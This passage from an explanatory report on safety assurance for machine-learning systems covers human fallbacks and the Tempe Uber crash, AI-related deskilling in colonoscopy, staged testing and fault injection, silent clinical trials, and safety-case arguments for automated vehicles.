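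These studies are much weaker evidence about how often a human fallback fails. The Delft participants had instructions to respond at once and got each request 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began, whereas a car owner might go months without a request. The samples are also small. Even if all 37 people in a study took over in time, that would only show a failure rate below 7.8% at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% would take 299 people with no failures.

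Most importantly, the car announces the handover in all of these experiments. If the model is wrong and no monitor detects the error, the car won't request a handover, and the person has to notice the error as well as respond to it.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

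| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object by radar and classified it as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Reclassified it as "other" and treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified it as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified it as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
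| 1.2 | Classified it as a bicycle in the car's path, found that steering around it was no longer possible, and began a one-second delay before any emergency response |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator turned the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her, and no sensor had failed. The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians stepping into the road away from a crossing, although the company trained its operators for that possibility.

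Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

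Besides the delay, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking immediately within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, compared with about 23 mph under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

The operator was the only remaining fallback. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and intervene in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards where she had put the phone 34% of the time, including for 5 of the last 6 seconds.

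NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the preceding curve. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Avoiding it may have been harder than the calculation suggests, because an operator also has to decide that the car won't brake by itself. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and waiting to be sure of that uses up the 1.9 seconds.

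The operator was both the monitor and the fallback. If a monitor misses 34% of errors instead of the 10% assumed in the stop-sign example, the hazard rate more than triples. One person on one night can't establish a general rate, but Uber could have estimated one from recordings, since every car had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

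The investigators gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to address automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency means watching a system too little because it seldom fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, so nobody else was there to notice that she had stopped watching.

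### Colonoscopy after AI

A doctor who uses AI has to work without it when it fails or isn't available. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined whether doctors who have become used to AI find fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in procedures without it.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after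 adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The comparison over time was not randomised, so something besides the use of AI may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. According to the paper, Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

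The results with AI make this more plausible. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues argue that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But a change in patients or workload would also lower both later figures. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063 per procedure.

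If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. The researchers say that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a period. They use this point to rule out other changes over time, but it also counts against rapid deskilling. They suggest that doctors become less motivated and focused, a change in attention that could be easier to reverse than lost skill.

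People can also pay less attention while they are using a model. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's output over other evidence, for example by accepting an unmarked image as clear. In one experiment, doctors became worse at finding breast cancer when they expected AI support. In another, colonoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. A person affected this way will tend to miss what the model misses, so tests of the person working without the model will underestimate how often both fail.

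### Deferring to clinicians

A medical model can reduce the need for constant monitoring by handing over only the cases it is unsure about. If the earlier classifier, which got 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, defers the 1,000 cases it is least confident about, it still makes 180 errors on the other 9,000. Suppose clinicians who are wrong on 5% of all cases are wrong on 20% of the deferred ones, because those are harder. They add 200 errors, for a total of 380, compared with 500 if either the model or the clinicians handled every case alone.

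The benefit depends on how clinicians perform on the deferred cases. If they get 26% of those cases wrong, the total rises to 440 and half the benefit is lost. At 32%, there is no benefit. A hospital therefore has to test its clinicians on the kind of cases the model defers, and repeat the test after they have worked with the model for a while.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a Swedish trial of a related arrangement, which randomly assigned about 80,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every scan in the group without AI. In the AI group, a model gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, and two radiologists generally read only the scans that scored 10, while one read the rest. Radiologists detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other, with 44% fewer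 readings in the AI group.

The score measured risk, not the model's uncertainty, and at least one radiologist still read every scan. The trial supports using a model to decide which cases a second person should review. It doesn't show what would happen if nobody reviewed the cases where the model was confident.

### When a person is the right choice

Bainbridge didn't conclude that people make bad fallbacks. She thought they could be impressive problem solvers when they had time, and her advice depends mainly on how fast the process can go wrong:

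| Situation | What she recommends |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can wait several minutes | Let the operator work out what is happening and take over |
| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | Use responses practised until they are automatic, and automate any steps the operator has no time for |
| Failure takes only a few seconds | Automate the response, or don't build the process if a failure would be unacceptable |

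Suppose a learned controller in a water plant lets a tank fill too fast. If the tank has room for 12 cubic metres and gains 0.4 cubic metres a minute, the operator has 30 minutes before it overflows. A float switch that works without the model can sound an alarm, and the operator can look at the tank and close a valve by hand. It makes little difference here whether the operator needs 3 seconds or 3 minutes to take over. The same operator could not serve as the fallback for a valve that had to close within a second.

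People can also use information that the designers never connected to the system. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training industrial staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The checks are therefore worth practising while the AI is working.

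### Which measures have evidence behind them

For emergencies that develop in seconds, the best-supported measure in the Tempe investigation is automatic braking that doesn't wait for the operator. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain, the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

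There is less evidence for measures meant to keep people attentive. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Both changes make sense, but the NTSB report includes no data on how much they reduced inattention. Uber also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. Two hours is still four times the half-hour limit Bainbridge gives for effective watching.

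She suggests that operators maintain their skills by taking manual control for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator where that isn't possible. Training fast reactions requires an accurate simulator, but a simple one is enough to teach how a process behaves. She would also have operators practise solving unfamiliar problems, because rehearsing known faults is not enough to prepare them for unknown ones.

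The Polish results are a reason to measure whether such practice works. The doctors did 47% of their later procedures without AI, far more manual work than a short period per shift would provide, and their detection rate still fell. Either regular practice didn't protect them, or the cause was something other than lost skill. A randomised crossover trial, which the researchers call for, could help separate these explanations.

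Drills can also measure how well operators work as a fallback. On a closed track, a team could have the car ignore a stop sign without warning, at a random point in a long and otherwise uneventful drive, with a second driver ready to brake. By recording whether each operator noticed, what they did and how long they took, the team could estimate how often operators fail to handle the silent errors that takeover experiments leave out. Each operator could provide only one or two results, because after the first surprise they would be watching for the next.

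## How are the model, monitor and fallback tested together before release?

Engineers test the complete system in stages, starting in a simulator, where a crash harms no one, and ending with a small release to real users. During testing they break parts of the system on purpose, because a good model's errors are too rare to wait for. Testing each part separately is not enough. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's strong benchmark score doesn't establish that the system around it behaves correctly or fails safely.

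### Why parts that pass alone can fail together

One reason to test the parts together is that their delays add up. Suppose the stop-sign car travels at 19 m/s, and its monitor compares the detector's output with a map. If the detector has reported no sign by 50 metres from a stop line on the map, the monitor signals and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². With a half-second brake delay, the car needs 39.6 metres to stop. That leaves 10.4 metres, or 0.55 seconds, for the monitor to signal and the switch to act. If the monitor and switch each take 0.3 seconds, both pass separate tests with a limit of 0.4 seconds. Together they take 0.6 seconds, and the car crosses the line at nearly 8 mph.

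Tests on stored images also leave out feedback, the effect of the model's output on its later inputs. Suppose the car's nose dips when it brakes, which pushes the sign out of the top of the picture. The detector stops reporting the sign, the controller releases the brakes, the nose rises and the sign reappears. This cycle might repeat until the car has passed the line. The same detector could get a perfect score on a recorded drive, because its outputs don't change the recording.

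Parts can also fail from the same cause. Earlier sections gave fog and low sun as examples, but the cause can also be inside the car. If the detector and monitor run on the same processor, one overload can delay both. Testing the monitor on an otherwise idle computer would not reveal this.

### The test ladder

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends testing in stages. Operators start on infrastructure built for testing, with simple, low-fidelity tests that allow quick changes. They then move to more realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop, and enter production only after "sufficient testing". The guidance doesn't define "sufficient", so each team has to decide in advance what test result would keep the system out of production.

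Developers of cars and medical models often add a period of silent running, the shadow mode described earlier, in which nobody acts on the model's outputs. With a limited release at the end, that makes five stages. For the stop-sign car they might look like this:

| Stage | Assumption it can refute | What it cannot show | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop simulation | The fallback can stop the car whenever the monitor might signal | Errors with causes that the simulator leaves out | The car runs a stop line although every part met its specification |
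| Hardware in the loop | The software meets its deadlines on the car's own computer | How real light and real roads affect the camera and brakes | A missed deadline that the system doesn't detect |
| Test track | The real car detects signs and brakes as the simulator predicts | How often difficult conditions occur on public roads | Stopping distances outside the predicted range |
| Silent running | The test data resemble the roads in the ODD | What would have happened if the car had acted on its outputs | Too many missed signs, or more alarms than the fallback can handle |
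| Limited release | Passengers, other drivers and support staff respond as the design assumes | The rate of rare hazards, and problems that need a large fleet | A hazard nobody had listed, or a fallback that didn't reach a safe state |

In closed-loop simulation, the model's output moves the simulated car, which changes the next image the model receives. Hardware-in-the-loop testing also uses a simulated road but runs the software on the real computer, sometimes with real sensors or brakes attached.

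An industrial plant can use the same stages, with a spare pump and tank in place of the test track. CISA notes that virtualized controllers (software copies of a plant's control devices) can speed up testing when the test doesn't need to model physical effects. In the earlier water-plant example, such a test could show whether the alarm reaches the operator, but not whether the tank overflows. CISA also tells operators to test for latency. Testing the return to manual control is worthwhile too, since a hand valve that nobody has turned for years may be stuck.

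If the system fails at one stage, the team should repair it and then repeat every earlier stage whose result the repair could affect.

### Fault injection

A detector that misses 1 sign in 2,700 makes an error for its monitor to catch about once every 11,000 miles. Fault injection introduces errors deliberately, so testers can measure how the rest of the system responds without waiting for errors to occur naturally.

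Tsai and Hariri define each injected fault by its type, trigger condition, duration, severity and expected hazard. They trigger faults near decision points to test whether the monitor reacts while the car can still recover. For the stop-sign car, hiding the sign from the start tests whether the monitor detects the fault, while hiding it after braking has begun tests whether the controller wrongly releases the brakes.

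The tester also has to choose where in the system to inject the fault. *FaultGene* (2026) uses hardware in the loop and injects faults into the sensors and the computer. It delays the timestamps on sensor data and treats a long enough delay as a lost frame. It shifts the recorded positions and angles of sensors to imitate misalignment. It also flips single bits in the processors and lets the resulting errors spread through later calculations.

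Injecting errors at the detector's output is simpler and gives the tester exact control, but it can give a misleading picture of the monitor. If the tester deletes a sign from the output, the camera image stays normal, so a monitor that looks for unusual images has nothing to detect. If the tester covers the lens instead, the same monitor may signal immediately. Neither test measures the monitor's miss rate on the detector's natural errors, which the event chain in the first section requires. Fault injection gives much better evidence about what happens after the monitor signals.

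### A short test plan for the stop-sign car

This plan uses the car described above, with a top speed of 19 m/s, a map check at 50 metres and a fallback that brakes at up to 6 m/s². The limits are illustrative:

| Injected fault | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Missing output: the detector reports no sign during the whole approach | The fallback commands braking at least 40 m before the line, and the car stops before it |
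| Late output: every detection arrives 0.6 s late | The system flags the delay within 0.2 s, and the car stops before the line |
| Wrong output: the detector places the sign 20 m too far away | The car stops before the line shown on the map |
| Confidently false output: a sign with a score of 0.99 where none exists | The car brakes no harder than 3 m/s² |
| Outside the ODD: visibility falls below 100 m during a drive | The car slows to 15 m/s within 5 s and parks off the road within 2 minutes |
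| Monitor disabled: the map check stops running | The system flags the loss within 0.5 s, and the car parks off the road within 2 minutes |
| Missing output with the monitor disabled | None: the car should drive through |

The bottom row checks the test itself. With the sign hidden and the map check off, nothing should stop the car, so the tester runs this case only in a simulator or on a closed track. If the car stops anyway, the fault may not be reaching the system, and the passes in the other rows may mean little. Bansal and colleagues had a similar check in their driving experiment. The learned system collided when it ran alone, which showed that the injected fault was dangerous.

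The tester should record the distance left over as well as whether the car passed. A brake command at 40 metres leaves only 0.4 metres to spare on a dry road, so if cars keep passing by that little, the team should probably make the map check earlier. The tester should also repeat each test at different speeds and on different slopes and surfaces. To support the 1% failure rate assumed for the fallback, the car would have to pass the missing-output test 299 times without a failure. Most of those runs could be in a simulator.

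The tests should also include the people who respond when the system fails. CISA recommends adding an AI system's new failure states, and ways to bypass the system, to existing safety and incident procedures. In the monitor-disabled test, the parked car should therefore call the real support line, and the tester should time how long someone takes to answer.

### Errors injected into 18,356 simulated crossings

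*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) used fault injection to compare the dangers of different perception errors. A simulated car had to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights. Five other vehicles had right of way and approached at up to 54 km/h, and the car's controller looked for a gap between them. The researchers altered the information passing from perception to control in 9,661 runs and left it unchanged in 8,695.

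Overall, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times higher with the injector on (95% confidence interval 2.51 to 3.85). The results varied a lot by type of error. The last column below is an estimate worked out from the published odds and their standard errors:

| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with no injection | Approximate share of runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3% |
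| Vehicle missed | 5.20 | 6.3% |
| Part of the view blocked | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| Directions shifted by 5° to 25° | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| Phantom vehicle added | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Information delayed by 0.29 or 0.58 s | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| Distances wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 (not statistically significant) | 1.9% |

The simulated car had no separate monitor or fallback, so these figures show the effects of uncaught errors. They suggest that, at a junction like this, a monitor would prevent more collisions by catching missed vehicles than by catching phantom ones. But the ranking of errors also depends on how severe the researchers made each one, and a two-second delay might well have ranked first. The controller was deliberately simple, and it crashed in 1.3% of crossings even without injected errors, which would make a car far too dangerous to use.

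The odds also understate the effect of a lasting error. In half of the runs with the injector on, the simulator used one random draw at the start to determine whether to apply the error. The probability of applying it ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged about 18%, so roughly four in five of these runs should have had no injected error.

That makes another result puzzling. The average minimum distance to other vehicles was 8.62 metres with the injector off and 7.02 metres with it on. If most runs with the injector on really had no injected error, the average for those error-free runs should have stayed fairly close to 8.62 metres, but the published variance figures imply that it was at most about 7.1 metres. For the errors alone to explain the drop from 8.62 to 7.02 metres, the car would have had to come within about half a metre of another vehicle, on average, in the runs that did have an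 error.

Something besides the injected errors probably differed between the two sets of runs, such as the time the injector added to each control cycle. Running the injector with the error probability set to zero would test this. The collision results are more convincing because the collision rate varied strongly with the error probability.

### Checking the simulator

Nascimento and colleagues don't claim that their simulator reproduces real sensors, and it doesn't need to for comparing errors at the controller's input. A team that wants to predict how a real car will behave needs to check the simulator against the car, usually by predicting the results of a track test before running it.

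Comparing only the final results of a simulator and a real car can hide errors that cancel. Suppose the real car has a brake delay of 0.5 seconds and slows at 6 m/s², while the simulator has a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 5.36 m/s². Both give a stopping distance of 43.3 metres from 20 m/s, so the simulator appears accurate, but from 10 m/s the real car needs 13.3 metres and the simulated one 12.3. Comparing when the brakes begin to act, as well as where the car stops, would expose both errors in a single run.

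The same is true of perception. A team could photograph 500 real signs, recreate the scenes in the simulator and run the detector on both sets. Suppose it misses 10 signs in each set, but only one sign is missed in both. The miss rates match, but the simulator is not reproducing what makes real signs hard to detect, so its miss rate may be wrong in other conditions. The team should therefore compare the results sign by sign.

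The smaller the margin in a test, the more accurate the simulator has to be. If the car has 0.4 metres to spare in a simulator that could be off by a metre, the result doesn't show whether the car passes.

A simulator's agreement with tests on a dry track is also weak evidence that it will be accurate for a wet road at night. This is a serious limitation, because teams most need simulators for conditions that are too rare or dangerous to stage. They can stage milder versions, such as a wet surface at low speed, and check whether the simulator's error grows as conditions get worse. If it does, they should not rely on the simulator for the extreme cases.

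### Silent trials

*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a silent trial at a New York cancer centre. The model uses images of lung tumour tissue to predict whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. The centre normally runs a rapid laboratory test for the mutation and then full genetic sequencing, which takes two to three weeks. The rapid test uses up tissue that the sequencing may need.

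The proposed system falls back on the existing rapid test when the model's score is neither very low nor very high. Otherwise the laboratory skips the test and treats the sample as negative if the score is very low or positive if it is very high. Positive samples still go on to sequencing.

The researchers used earlier samples to choose three pairs of thresholds. The model did much worse there on tumours that had spread (an area under the curve of 0.760) than on primary tumours (0.896), so the researchers limited the trial to primary tumours, in effect narrowing the ODD before the next stage.

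The silent trial ran from May to August 2024 and covered 197 samples, with sequencing results as the correct answers. The area under the curve was 0.890, close to the earlier figure. The thresholds that skipped the most tests would have avoided 43% of them. Of the samples this workflow classified as negative, 96.3% were negative, compared with 95.4% for the rapid test alone in earlier years. The strictest thresholds would have avoided only 18% of tests, compared with an expected 25%.

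The trial is encouraging but too small to establish Campanella and colleagues' conclusion that the new workflow is no worse than the old one. The 95% confidence interval for the 96.3% runs from 93.0% to 99.2%, which includes values below the old figure. Most samples would also still have had the rapid test, so the combined result partly measures that test. Counting errors separately among the roughly 85 samples that would have skipped it would check the model more directly.

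Every patient in the trial received the usual care, so the trial couldn't show whether skipping tests leaves more tissue for sequencing or how doctors would use a result that arrives in 44 minutes instead of two days. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise notes that silent running can test speed, data compatibility and failure modes, but can't directly establish that a model reduces pathologists' workload.

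Other silent trials have found larger problems. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system that finds side effects of cancer treatment in doctors' notes. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92 on stored notes but 0.72 to 0.79 on 884 new notes over three months. They attribute the drop to changes in the notes and the mix of patients. Some of the drop may be due to a difference in scoring, since the lower scores also covered the severity and cause of each side effect.

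*The silent trial*, a 2022 paper, describes a model that predicted blocked kidneys in infants. In a silent trial, the model's area under the curve fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. The failure did not affect anyone's treatment because clinicians had not seen the model's predictions.

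*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that a 2026 review of such trials found no formal guidance and wide variation in terminology and reporting. A hospital therefore has to decide, before it sees any data, how long the trial will run, what thresholds to use and what result would stop it.

During silent running in a car, a human driver brakes for the signs. A driver who slows early gives the detector more frames of each sign than the car's own controller would, which makes the detector look better than it is. The team should therefore count only the frames before the driver starts to brake. In a plant, the main concern is keeping the silent model away from the controls. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access back in. This recommendation is meant for security, but following it also leaves a wrong output with no direct route to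 a valve.

### Limited release

When people act on a model's outputs, their actions can change the results used to judge the model. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns of such feedback loops. For example, if a correct warning leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the illness never develops, the warning looks like a false alarm. A hospital can avoid this by comparing the outcomes of patients treated with and without the model, ideally after assigning patients to the two groups at random.

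The company might start by releasing ten of its stop-sign cars on a few mapped streets in daylight, with staff ready to recover any that get stuck. This can reveal problems such as drivers behind the cars braking late, or passengers opening the doors during a minimal risk stop, but ten cars cannot drive far enough to measure how often a rare hazard occurs. The company should decide in advance what would end the release and check that it can withdraw the cars quickly.

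### What needs retesting after a change

A change calls for new tests if it removes the evidence for an assumption. These are some common cases:

| Change | What the old tests no longer support | Where to start again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Its error rate, and the monitor's miss rate on its errors | Verification data, then closed-loop simulation |
| New monitor threshold | The alarm rate and the load on the fallback | Recorded drives, then fault injection |
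| New computer or operating system | Response times | Hardware in the loop |
| New or moved camera | Detection distances and confidence thresholds | Pictures of the same signs from both cameras, then the track |
| New town or hospital | The match between test data and surroundings | Silent running at the new site |

A new sensor can change a model's scores for individual inputs even when its overall performance stays about the same. Campanella and colleagues had 224 slides scanned on three machines. The area under the curve, measured on slightly larger sets of slides, was similar for each machine, between 0.870 and 0.884. But the model's scores for the same slides on one scanner had a correlation of only about 0.83 with its scores on each of the other two.

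They take this as evidence that the model is robust. It is weaker evidence that the proposed workflow is, because the area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores, while the decision to skip a test depends on fixed thresholds such as 0.004 and 0.999. A new scanner could shift scores across those thresholds without changing the area under the curve. Before switching scanners, a laboratory should rescan a set of slides and count how many would get a different decision.

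Moving to a new site changes several things at once. The same model had an area under the curve of 0.870 across all the outside data, but only 0.772 on 95 slides from a hospital in Gothenburg. The cause of the gap is unclear because the sample is small and the hospital used a different scanner and a different genetic test. The lower result still justifies a silent trial in Gothenburg before anyone there skips a rapid test.

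Teams that update their software every few weeks can't repeat every stage of testing each time. They can keep a set of simulated tests that includes every injected fault and every past failure, run it after each update, and repeat the later stages when a change affects what those stages tested. Fleet growth should also count as a change, because Waymo's requests for human confirmation worked with a small fleet but overloaded its staff with a large one. A company could rerun a simulated power cut each time its fleet doubles.

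## What must developers show to regulators and assessors?

Developers usually have to present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that their system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Some rules also set a numerical safety target for the whole system, but none of those described below limits how often a learned component may be wrong. Developers have to work out that limit themselves and defend it.

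### How a safety case fits together

Suppose a detector finds all 8,087 stop signs in a test. To conclude that the car is safe, somebody has to explain why those signs resemble the ones on the road, why missing 1 sign in 2,700 is acceptable, and what happens when the detector does miss one. A safety case sets out these steps by joining four kinds of statement:

| Part | In the stop-sign example |
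|---|---|
| Claim | The detector satisfies its safety requirements |
| Context | The ODD, the camera, and the software that uses the detector's output |
| Assumption | The vehicle's safety analysis produced the right requirements |
| Evidence | Results on the verification images |

If the context included snow, the same results would no longer support the claim, because nobody tested the detector in snow. The car can also be unsafe despite perfect results if the assumption is false.

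The AMLAS guidance from Hawkins and colleagues provides templates for such arguments. Its six stages are scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers use the results of their work to fill in part of the argument. They draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that splits a broad claim into narrower ones until a piece of evidence can support each one.

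AMLAS covers only the learned component. In an AMLAS safety case, developers' top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements the vehicle's engineers gave it, and they assume that those requirements are correct. An assessor could therefore find every claim in that safety case supported and still not know whether the vehicle is safe. In the safety case for the whole vehicle, developers must turn the assumption into a claim and support it with its own evidence.

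### One branch of the stop-sign argument

In the AMLAS template, one branch of the argument for Hawkins's stop-sign detector runs like this:

1. The detector satisfies its safety requirements on the roads in its ODD.
2. To show this, the team argues that its machine-learning requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, correctly expresses those safety requirements, and that the model meets it.
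3. The model has to meet the requirement both in ordinary conditions and across the listed ranges of weather, light and sign damage.
4. For fog, the evidence is that the model kept the required score up to a haze level of 0.5.

The branch is weakest at step 2. Hawkins writes that the team has to justify the 0.90 but gives no justification, and an earlier section showed that a detector could reach 0.90 while missing the same tenth of the signs every time. The haze results, however good, support only the claim that the model scores 0.90.

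To get the missing evidence, AMLAS suggests having experts review the requirements or simulating a system that meets them. For the stop sign, the team could simulate a detector that scores exactly 0.90 because it misses the same tenth of signs in every frame. If the simulated car runs those stop lines, the team learns, without training a model, that the requirement is too weak.

Hawkins's example also leaves out part of the argument, because it stops at verification of the component. AMLAS requires claims about deployment as well as development, and ISO/PAS 8800, the specification he is illustrating, requires tests of the integrated system and validation in the vehicle. He acknowledges that the example covers only some of the requirements, so it demonstrates the method but is not a complete safety case.

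### SMIRK's argument

Borg and colleagues published a complete AMLAS argument for SMIRK's pedestrian detector. It starts from the requirement that SMIRK brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into a requirement to identify pedestrians (the "if") and a requirement to reject objects that don't resemble the training data (the "only if").

One claim in the "if" branch is that the detector performs as required in every situation within the ODD. The evidence includes separate results for groups such as children, running pedestrians and partly hidden ones. On the verification images, the detector missed 165 of 1,031 partly hidden pedestrians, or 16%. With the out-of-distribution detector switched on, the system missed 226, or 22%. SMIRK's requirements allow it to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Both rates would exceed that limit if it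 applied to partly hidden pedestrians alone, but the team applied it to all pedestrians together, a group about 84 times as large.

The detector also missed exactly 165 pedestrians within 50 metres in total, so it probably missed nobody at that range who was in full view. SMIRK's ODD has no other objects that could hide a pedestrian, so those not in full view were presumably at the edge of the image, as somebody stepping into the road would be. Missing them in a few frames may not matter if the detector finds them once they are fully in view, and SMIRK never started braking late in its simulated encounters. Borg and colleagues recorded the weakness in the log of erroneous behaviour that AMLAS requires, and concluded that SMIRK meets all its requirements. An assessor could reasonably disagree, since the requirement covers all situations in the ODD.

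The "only if" branch relies on the out-of-distribution detector. The detector couldn't reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. SMIRK acts when a collision is less than 4 seconds away. A car approaching an object at less than 2.5 m/s is already within 10 metres by then, so nothing checks whether the object is unfamiliar. Needless braking at that speed is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the claim should exclude such slow approaches.

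If SMIRK rejects an object, it doesn't brake. The argument that this is acceptable depends on the driver still being in control, but it includes no evidence about what drivers do, and a driver who hasn't braked 4 seconds before a collision may well be distracted. A missed pedestrian still makes the car no more dangerous than one without SMIRK, unless drivers pay less attention because they trust the system.

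To show that the requirements were right, the team used a Fagan inspection, a formal review in which each reviewer reads a document from an assigned perspective. It led to two additional requirements, on pedestrians' size and appearance. But a review can't make up for borrowing a limit instead of deriving it from a tolerable hazard rate. Both examples are therefore weakest in how they get from the vehicle's safety requirement to the figure that the model has to reach.

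### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. She would rather they tried to show how it could be unsafe.

The usual example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed it when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that they had treated the work as paperwork.

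SMIRK shows milder signs of the same problem. All the reviewers in the Fagan inspection came from organisations on the paper's author list, and the team tested one requirement against 3% instead of the written 1%. Borg and colleagues published everything, so they clearly weren't hiding it, but confirmation bias doesn't require an intention to mislead.

Defenders of safety cases reply that every method of approval depends on people judging evidence, and that a written argument at least lets others find the gaps. SMIRK supports them, since readers can spot the 3% only because the team published both the requirement and the test. But others will find the gaps only if they read the case carefully. SMIRK needed 34 documents and datasets for a car that never meets more than one pedestrian at a time, and the safety case for a real car would be much longer.

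Another reply is to have developers search for reasons why a claim might be false. In their Assurance 2.0 approach, the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call these reasons defeaters and ask developers to record how they dealt with each. One defeater for the stop-sign case is that the detector learned from German roads, where most signs are on the right. The team then has to test it on British roads or narrow the claim.

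It also helps if people who don't benefit from approval do the searching. Independence isn't enough, since an independent adviser endorsed the Nimrod's flawed safety case. Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases". Leveson also complains that nobody has properly compared safety cases with other ways of regulating, and the replies to her don't provide that comparison.

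### Road vehicles

The main engineering standards for cars are voluntary, although regulators and courts may treat them as the state of the art. ISO 26262 assigns each hazard a risk class based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. Its target for the most demanding class is fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour. It sets no such target for software faults and instead calls for stricter development methods as the risk class rises.

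For functional insufficiencies, developers using ISO 21448 test the system in known hazardous situations and then search for unknown ones. They have to set and justify a criterion for acceptable remaining risk, but the standard doesn't specify a number.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI. According to Hawkins, developers must be able to trace each AI safety requirement to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error. They must also choose a pass/fail criterion for each test of an AI component. If the AI meets its requirements in only some conditions (for example, if a detector works only in light fog), they must report this to the engineers responsible for the vehicle.

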